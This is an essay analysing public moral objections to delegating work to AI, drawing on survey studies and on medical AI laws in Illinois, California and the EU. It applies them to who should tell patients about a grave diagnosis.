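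Showing that the two messengers perform equally well would take an even larger study. To be reasonably confident that AI leaves at most five more patients in every hundred coping badly, researchers would need about 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, which would mean recruiting about 10,000 volunteers.

They would also have to decide what to compare, because a doctor at the bedside differs from an AI on a phone both in who explains the result and in whether anyone is there. They could separate these by having either a doctor or an AI explain the result, with a nurse sitting with half the patients in each group. If patients did well with the AI and the nurse but badly with the AI alone, the hospital would learn that patients needed company more than a human to explain the scan.

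Even this trial would leave out some of the patients the question concerns most. Volunteers would have to accept either messenger, and the participant who didn't want AI telling her about a brain tumour would presumably refuse.

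## Which work the public would keep from AI on principle

A patient who refuses to hear about a brain tumour from AI may doubt that AI would break the news well, or she may think AI shouldn't break it at all. In their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much of the American public's resistance to AI comes from each objection, across 940 occupations.

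### Asking the same question twice

In the survey reported in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), 2,357 adults each rated ten occupations drawn at random, which gave about 25 ratings per occupation. Participants read an official description of each job and said whether AI, given what it can do now, should assist the workers and whether it should take over their core tasks. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that outperforms people at those tasks and costs much less.

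With current AI, a majority supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations. With better and cheaper AI, this rose to 58.3%, an increase of about 266 occupations. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about performance.

The near doubling could reflect a much smaller shift in opinion. If 12 of a job's 25 raters support automating it today, and 13 would with better AI, one person's change of mind adds the job to the list. The second question also changed both the AI's performance and its price, so the price may have persuaded some people.

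To measure objections of principle, Friis and Riley asked participants how much they agreed with seven statements, including that the job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI becomes and that they would feel betrayed to find AI doing it. They averaged the seven answers into a "moral repugnance" score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above 4, the midpoint. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12% of occupations met this standard, or about 113 of the 940.

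That share depends partly on the size of the survey, because 25 raters per job give wide confidence intervals. If a job's ratings had a hypothetical standard deviation of 1.8, its average would have to exceed about 4.7 to qualify. A larger survey would probably have added some jobs that people object to more mildly.

Many occupations also fall between the two explanations. Even with the better and cheaper AI, 41.7% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, but only 12% were morally repugnant to automate. So for at least about 30% of occupations, most people didn't support automation but didn't clearly think it would be wrong. Some may have doubted that the AI would really be better and cheaper. Others may have worried about workers losing their jobs, which is a reason against automating but not a view about who ought to perform the task.

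People objected much less to using AI to help a human worker. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94–96% of respondents accepted this.

### The jobs people refused to hand over

Clergy had the highest of the ten scores Harvard charted (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62), and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17. The Harvard Business School AI Institute sees caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as common features of the protected jobs.

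People probably had different reasons for protecting these jobs. The personal-act view fits clergy and therapists, since people go to them partly to have somebody listen. The answerability view better fits hearing officers, who have to justify their decisions about people. Neither view explains athletes. A robot that outran every sprinter would wrong nobody, but few people would care who won a race between robots. This looks like one of Susskind's preference limits, although the athletes' score is almost as high as the judges'. Someone who agrees that a job should be off-limits to machines may therefore mean that automating it would be pointless rather than wrong.

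Doctors aren't among the ten occupations in Harvard's chart. Their work includes care and emotional labour, which people tend to keep from AI, but also a lot of analysis, which people are more willing to hand over (biostatisticians scored 2.54). We could learn little about disclosure even from an exact score for doctors, because it would cover both telling a man that he is dying and checking his potassium levels.

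Downes and colleagues argue that people decide what to keep from AI by task rather than by job. They asked academics and communications professionals what they do and don't use AI for. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A doctor might similarly let AI summarise a scan but not tell the patient what it shows.

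The work people would keep from AI on principle may also differ by country. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors and judges. Fears varied substantially by country and occupation.

### Objections that survive good results

In 2018, before chatbots became popular, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews the reasons researchers have since given for this reluctance. People think the stakes are too high, doubt that AI can match human moral reasoning or grasp the details of a situation, and want someone to be accountable. The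 first two reasons are mostly about performance and should carry less weight as AI improves, but the demand for accountability may not fade.

Elisabeth Paulson and Kirk Bansak tried to separate people's preference for a human from their beliefs about performance. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs*, they asked 9,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm for approving a loan or deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. With performance controlled for, people still favoured the human, by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 for release.

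These gaps are small, and choices also depended on what people already believed. For pretrial release, 63% of those who thought humans were better at such decisions chose the human, while 56% of those who thought algorithms were better chose the algorithm. If only beliefs about performance mattered, and both groups held them equally firmly, the two figures should be about the same. The difference suggests that some people want a human judge for reasons other than performance.

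*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, four studies from the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's laboratory, looks for people who would oppose AI even if it performed better. The researchers first analysed moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They found that the headlines moralized AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food, and that this moralization of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

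Headlines show how journalists write, so the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents said they would still object even if AI proved safe and beneficial. They also tended to think that using AI this way a little was as wrong as using it a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered (AI art, AI companions and legal AI).

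This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that most resistance fades. Only a minority of people oppose a use outright, so a majority can come to support using AI for a job even if its firmest opponents do not change their minds.

Moral opposition also seems to affect what people do. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less.

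Opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views, but a single underlying attitude best explained their answers about very different uses of AI. The researchers infer that people have a general moral feeling about AI first and find practical reasons later. That may be true of many people, but someone who holds a principle about human work could show the same pattern. She would apply the principle to both art and law, and might mention practical risks because she expects them to persuade others.

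Someone who ignores consequences may still have thought about the matter, as a person may have who says that slavery would be wrong even if it made everyone richer. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) takes up this problem in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* In Inzlicht's summary, she grants that non-negotiable opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moral attitudes form.

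### Predicting what people will accept

People object to some uses of AI more than others, so their moral attitudes to it are not only a general feeling. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, such as having a romantic relationship with a robot or letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each participant saw 12 of them. For each use, they ticked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was.

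Together, the five qualities predicted the average acceptability of the uses very accurately. Risk and benefit fit the performance view, and accountability fits the answerability view. Dishonesty matches the complaint about a machine that claims to be sorry. None of the five matches the choice view, though people might find many of these uses more acceptable if everyone affected had agreed to them.

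Participants ticked the qualities just before they rated the same uses, so someone who already disliked a use may have called it dishonest or unnatural for that reason. Eriksson and colleagues therefore ran a check that gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. But "unnatural" is still hard to interpret, because it could mean that a relationship with a robot lacks something a relationship needs, or only that it is strange.

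People also disagreed a good deal. Differences between the uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance.

Some reasons for keeping a task have nothing to do with what anybody is owed. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and found that respondents were less keen to automate a task if they worried about losing personal fulfilment. A doctor, for example, may want to keep sitting with frightened patients because it makes her job worth doing, but that doesn't entitle them to her company.

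### Whether revulsion is evidence

If most people would be appalled to learn that an AI was hearing confessions or raising children, would that show that using AI this way is wrong?

The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known argument that it might in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay about human cloning. He argued that revulsion can express a deep wisdom which reason can't fully put into words. Most people, for example, are certain that it is wrong to eat a dead relative. Their certainty is much stronger than any argument they could give for it, but they don't conclude that they should be less certain.

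Defenders of revulsion can add that every moral argument relies on some unproven conviction. The performance view, for example, relies on the conviction that suffering is bad. If that conviction counts as evidence, it seems arbitrary to ignore a widespread conviction that clergy should be human.

But people have often felt moral revulsion at things they later accepted. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans condemned life insurance as gambling on death or putting a price on human life. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer traced how this changed. Insurers sold few policies until the 1840s, when sales began to grow quickly. By the end of the century, many people thought a good husband owed his family a policy. Life insurance greatly helped widows who had children and no income, at no obvious loss to their husbands.

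Kass accepted that people now tolerate some things that once revolted them, though he didn't think this was always an improvement. One case of revulsion that faded shows that revulsion can be mistaken, not that it usually is. But defenders of revulsion as a moral guide need a way to tell wise revulsion from mistaken revulsion. They can't rely on the strength of the feeling, because people can be just as certain when they are revolted by something harmless.

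Whether revulsion at AI is evidence that delegating to it is wrong depends on what causes the revulsion. It isn't evidence if people would feel the same about any unfamiliar technology, and the number of people who feel it adds little if they picked it up from the same films and headlines. Self-interest could also contribute, since Friis and Riley found that the occupations people resist automating tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White workers and women. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because childcare is badly paid in the United States and came second on the list.

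Differences in opposition between jobs are better evidence of principled objections than the overall level of dislike. Fear of new technology might explain general unease about AI, but not why people object so much more to an AI priest than to an AI filing clerk. The simplest explanation is that they think being human is part of what a priest offers. They could be wrong, but that belief is about the work itself.

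The revulsion at life insurance was partly reasonable, too. In eighteenth-century England, people bet on when strangers would die by taking out policies on their lives. Parliament banned this in 1774 by requiring buyers to have a genuine interest in the life they insured. People disgusted by life insurance as a whole had noticed something bad in part of it. Likewise, people horrified by the imagined automated call about ovarian cancer may be reacting mainly to the woman being alone.

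Even if people stop objecting, that won't settle whether delegating these tasks is wrong. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI tend to accept more of its uses. Some may have learned that their fears were groundless, while others may have been more accepting to begin with or have become used to going without something. People could judge life insurance by what happened to the widows, but someone who has only ever confessed to a machine would find it harder to tell whether anything was missing.

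## What limits on delegation would follow

Legislatures have started to limit what AI may do in medicine without settling whether delegating such tasks is wrong. Limits on using AI to tell a patient about a grave diagnosis could take five main forms. A rule could ban AI from giving the news, require a person unless the patient prefers AI, allow AI unless the patient asks for a person, require hospitals to say that they used AI, or divide the task between AI and people.

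Versions of all five already exist in law. Some rest on doubts about how well AI performs, so better AI would weaken the case for them. Others would make sense even if AI performed as well as people.

### Bans

The strictest of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which has regulated the use of AI in therapy since 1 August 2025. A licensed therapist may use AI to schedule appointments and keep records, though she needs the client's consent to use it on recorded sessions. She may not let it detect clients' emotions, make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to somebody in distress. Doctors identify and respond to patients' feelings in the same way in the emotions step of SPIKES. But the Act covers services meant to diagnose, treat or improve mental health,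 so it probably doesn't stop a hospital from using AI to tell patients they have cancer.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI. Much of this justification would disappear if an AI were as good as a competent therapist, because it would be hard to call that AI unqualified. The ban would remain, since the Act has no exception for AI shown to perform well. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes another stated aim, to protect the jobs of qualified providers. That reason would still apply, but it concerns what the state owes therapists rather than their clients.

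Supporters of the answerability view could defend the Act for different reasons, which would still apply however good AI became. A state can take away the licence of a therapist who harms a client, and a therapist who uses AI for support tasks keeps "full responsibility" for its output.

The personal-act view gives the strongest support to a similar ban on AI giving patients grave news, if hospitals owe patients an act that only a person can do. The answerability view supports banning AI only from making the decisions that such news can include. The choice view counts against a ban, because some patients would rather hear the news from AI. Someone who holds the performance view might accept a ban while AI does the job badly, or to stop hospitals from delegating just to save money. But a ban would not add doctors, so patients would wait longer where doctors are scarce.

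California's SB 1120 bans health insurers from delegating to AI any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent provider has to make that decision. The law has applied since January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Unlike a hospital, an insurer that is short of doctors can comply with such a ban by approving more claims, so its patients need not wait longer, though they may eventually pay higher premiums.

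Much of the argument for SB 1120 was about how well AI performs. A California State Assembly committee analysis warned that AI can reinforce human bias while making it look mathematically neutral. But people were also angry about refusals. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, and that critics accused them of lacking human empathy. More accurate AI wouldn't address that criticism, and SB 1120 doesn't either, because an insurer's doctor can refuse a claim without feeling anything for the patient.

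The answerability view gives the law a better basis, one that would still hold if AI performed as well as people. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay can reasonably ask somebody to justify the refusal, while few people want a justification for an approval.

### A person by default or on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, combines two of the limits, human decision by default and human intervention on request. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In both cases, the person can still contest the decision and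 ask for a human to intervene. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 would still apply if AI performed as well as people. If a flawless system correctly refuses a man a loan, he can still insist that a person look at his case. This right fits the answerability view, and the exception for consent fits the choice view. But Article 22 covers only decisions, and telling a patient accurately what a scan shows normally isn't one. A hospital could probably have AI tell every patient their results without breaching Article 22, as long as people decided on treatment.

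The article may soon change. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would make automated decisions easier. The Council of the EU's compromise draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept both the wording about a right, which the Commission had wanted to replace, and the right to human intervention. But the draft's preamble would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Any line could change before the two agree, and the existing article applies until then.

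When a hospital has to break bad news, the default matters because many patients won't say whether they want a doctor or AI. In a made-up example, 40 out of 100 patients want a doctor, 20 want AI, and 40 don't mind and leave the form blank. If the hospital sends a doctor unless the patient chooses AI, doctors have 80 conversations, which take about 53 hours at 40 minutes each. If it uses AI unless the patient asks for a doctor, doctors have at most 40 conversations, which take about 27 hours. But perhaps ten of the patients who want a doctor are too ill or too shy to ask. They will get AI and will appear in the hospital's records as content with it.

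The personal-act view favours sending a doctor by default, which protects those ten. On the performance view, the hospital should weigh their distress against what doctors could do for other patients in the hours saved. The choice view permits either rule, but a hospital that relies on requests has to make it easy for patients to request a doctor. Under either rule, the hospital has to ask patients what they prefer before it has the result.

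### Saying that AI was used

California's AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, takes the least demanding approach. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

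All four positions can support a duty to tell patients when AI wrote a message. A patient who doesn't know this can't object to it, and she may ask the wrong person what the message means. Disclosure also prevents the deception that is wrong on the personal-act view. On the performance view, the main drawback of disclosure is the label effect, but this was small in several of the experiments, and patients may trust the hospital more if it discloses.

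The notice takes almost no staff time, but instructions for reaching a human are useful only if somebody answers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* says the guarantee of human involvement should help patients avoid "doom loops". But patients in a hospital with too few nurses may still wait days for a reply.

The duty has a large exception. A clinic doesn't have to mention AI if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exception among the amendments made to the bill during its passage. The exception makes sense if lawmakers were worried about errors, because it gives clinics a reason to have a clinician check the message, and a clinician can catch errors. It makes much less sense if they wanted patients to know who or what wrote the message,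 since a review doesn't change that.

A duty to disclose the use of AI would still apply if AI performed as well as a person, but AB 3030 seems to treat the notice mainly as a warning about quality. Supporters of the answerability view could still defend the law's exception for messages that a clinician has reviewed, provided the clinician examined the message closely enough to answer for it.

### The nominal human

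Suppose a doctor has half an hour to approve 60 AI-written messages. She can give each one 30 seconds, which is enough to read it but not to open the patient's scan. It is doubtful whether that counts as a review under AB 3030. But the clinic believes it is exempt and leaves out the notice that AI wrote the message, so her patients are unlikely to challenge the review.

European regulators have begun to look at humans of this kind. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and reports an €825 million fine for Uber over such decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, has chosen automated recruitment as the focus of its joint enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* raises the question of who is really deciding when a recruiter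 can reject somebody with one click and seldom sees grounds for overruling the software.

The better the AI performs, the harder it is to spot a reviewer who approves its work without checking it. If one in 200 AI-drafted messages contains a mistake, a careful doctor will approve 199 and a careless one will approve all 200, so their records will look almost the same. The hospital could occasionally give doctors a draft with a deliberate mistake to see whether they catch it, while making sure the draft never reaches a patient. It could also ask them to record their own view of a case before seeing the AI's, though this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

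Some of these arrangements satisfy one position but not another:

| What the doctor does with AI's words | Personal-act view | Answerability view | Choice view, if the patient asked for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them aloud at the bedside, unchecked | Satisfied if she means them and attends to the patient | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if the patient knows about the AI and accepts it |
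| Checks them against the scan, signs and sends them | Satisfied only if she also gives the patient her attention | Satisfied if she can defend any decisions they contain | Depends on whether the patient wanted a person to check the news or to deliver it |
| Signs and sends them unchecked | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

On the performance view, all three are acceptable if patients do well. But on this view a hospital has little reason to pay a doctor to sign messages she hasn't checked, except that her name comforts patients because they assume she has checked them.

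A shortage of staff makes it more likely that human involvement will be only nominal. If a rule requires a human but sets no minimum time per case, the cheapest way for a hospital to comply is to give each doctor as many cases as possible. Public opinion may not prevent this, since most people in the experiments on judges were satisfied even when a human barely examined the algorithm's recommendation. Requiring fewer human reviews could therefore produce better ones. If only three of the 60 messages contain a treatment decision, the doctor could spend ten minutes on each of those and let the other 57 go out with a notice that AI wrote them.

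### Dividing the task

Sorting the messages in this way already divides the task between the doctor and the AI. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, suggests another division in the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* She thinks AI can help by estimating what is likely to happen to a patient. But a survival chance below 5% doesn't by itself show what anyone ought to do. People would view that figure differently for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has been ill for years, feels that life has been wonderful and doesn't want to go through treatment again.

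Brendel would also want people present even if a robot did the surgery because its results were better. Her reason is that important events in life should keep their human meaning. This is close to the personal-act view, though she would apparently be satisfied if a nurse held the patient's hand while the robot operated.

All four positions are compatible with dividing a task between people and AI, but they differ on which parts people should keep. The answerability view reserves decisions for people, and the personal-act view reserves attention. On the choice view, each patient can say what matters. On the performance view, people should keep the parts they do better than AI, and there may be few of these.

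Dividing the work between AI and people can also direct human attention to those who need it soonest. *Can AI Deliver Compassion?* (Handler, 2024) describes a system at Stanford that picks out urgent messages from patients who may be in a mental health crisis. It cut response times from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes by helping specialists find those messages.

Dividing a task between an AI and a doctor requires fewer doctors than banning its delegation, but it creates handovers, where mistakes happen. An AI might leave a question about pain for the doctor, who assumes that the AI has already answered it. Someone has to check what the patient has heard, which also takes time.

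Cancer specialists have proposed principles for AI that patients deal with directly. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Oncology Researchers Raise Ethics Concerns Posed by Patient-facing Artificial Intelligence* summarises a paper by Amar Kelkar, Gregory Abel and colleagues on remote consultations, remote health monitoring, and health coaching. Their principles are human dignity, patient autonomy, equity and justice, regulatory oversight, and collaboration. To protect autonomy, Kelkar wants patients to know whether a recommendation came from their doctor or from an algorithm, which supports a duty to disclose the use of AI. He also wants developers to promote equity by training AI on data that reflect the whole population, a performance requirement that better AI could meet.

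Dignity is harder to classify. Kelkar and colleagues assert that AI, "no matter how sophisticated", can't achieve the empathy and compassion possible with human caregivers, and they fear that depending on it too much could make care impersonal. If they mean patients will feel less cared for, the experiments with written messages give some reason to doubt it. But they might mean patients will lack something even when they feel just as well cared for, and that claim needs the personal-act view to support it.

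Their principles can also conflict. In a region without cancer specialists, equity may favour using AI because it could give patients an explanation weeks earlier, while dignity, as Kelkar and colleagues understand it, may favour waiting for a person to give it.

### A grave diagnosis in three settings

In a cancer clinic with enough staff, a consultant can see every patient on the day the result arrives, so having a person give the news by default would add almost no waiting. Supporters of all four positions could accept this default. Supporters of the performance view might prefer AI if it explained the scan better, but patients could hear the news from a consultant and put their remaining questions to an AI afterwards. Banning AI from giving the news would achieve little more than the default, and it would stop the man who wants to hear it from a machine so that nobody sees him cry. The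 clinic can ask patients which they prefer when it orders the biopsy. Since its consultants have time, the clinic also has no excuse for letting them sign AI's decisions without reading them.

A rural hospital with a three-week wait for the specialist has a harder choice. A ban on AI explaining scans would make every patient wait, and patients with a right to ask for the specialist would still have to wait if they used it. But the hospital probably has nurses, and one of them could sit with the patient this week while an AI explains the scan, once the specialist has checked the result and any decision against treatment. The specialist could then talk to the patient by video. The patient would have the nurse's attention and a specialist who can answer for the decisions, though no one person would provide both.

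The hospital might need this arrangement only briefly. Suppose the specialist has ten hours a week for these conversations and spends 40 minutes on each, so she sees 15 patients a week. If 15 new patients also arrive each week, a three-week wait means the queue stays at 45 people. Now suppose the AI and the nurse do most of the explaining, and the specialist needs only 15 minutes per patient, including her checks. She can see 40 a week, so the queue shrinks by 25 a week and is gone in less than two weeks. She can then go back to 40 minutes each, with hardly any wait, until a busy month creates a new backlog. A patient who asks for a doctor could also see one within days.

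If 20 new patients arrived each week, her ten hours would not be enough for a 40-minute conversation with each of them. The hospital would have to keep using the AI or arrange for more specialist hours. Brendel hopes that AI could help care for people with no doctor within a day's travel, who may otherwise have nobody. The hospital should still keep looking for a specialist.

The third patient is at home at eleven at night when her biopsy report appears online under the rules on immediate release, and she pastes it into a chatbot. The four laws give her little protection. AB 3030 covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, but she went to the chatbot herself. The Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which might include a general chatbot. Nobody is making a decision that Article 22 or SB 1120 would cover.

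Banning chatbots from explaining grave results would leave a patient with a report she can't understand. It might not even keep the news from her. If the chatbot explained her cholesterol test last month but refuses to explain her biopsy, she can guess that the result is bad.

Limits on how the chatbot answers would help her more. Before explaining the report, it could ask how much she wants to know and whether anybody is with her. It should make clear that it has only the information in the report, and it shouldn't claim to be sorry. These limits require no hospital staff, and people holding any of the positions could support them, though on the personal-act view she would still lack a person's attention.

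The hospital could print a nurse's telephone number at the top of every grave report. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford informatics researcher whom Handler quotes, says people often need mental health support most at around four in the morning, when nobody is available. She thinks chatbots could fill that gap, but hospitals could also share a nurse. If the hospitals in a region released 60 grave reports a week, and a quarter of those patients rang at night for 40 minutes each, the calls would take ten hours a week. One nurse on duty each night could handle most of them. Without access to the patients' records and time to read them, the nurse might end up reading out a chatbot's explanation.
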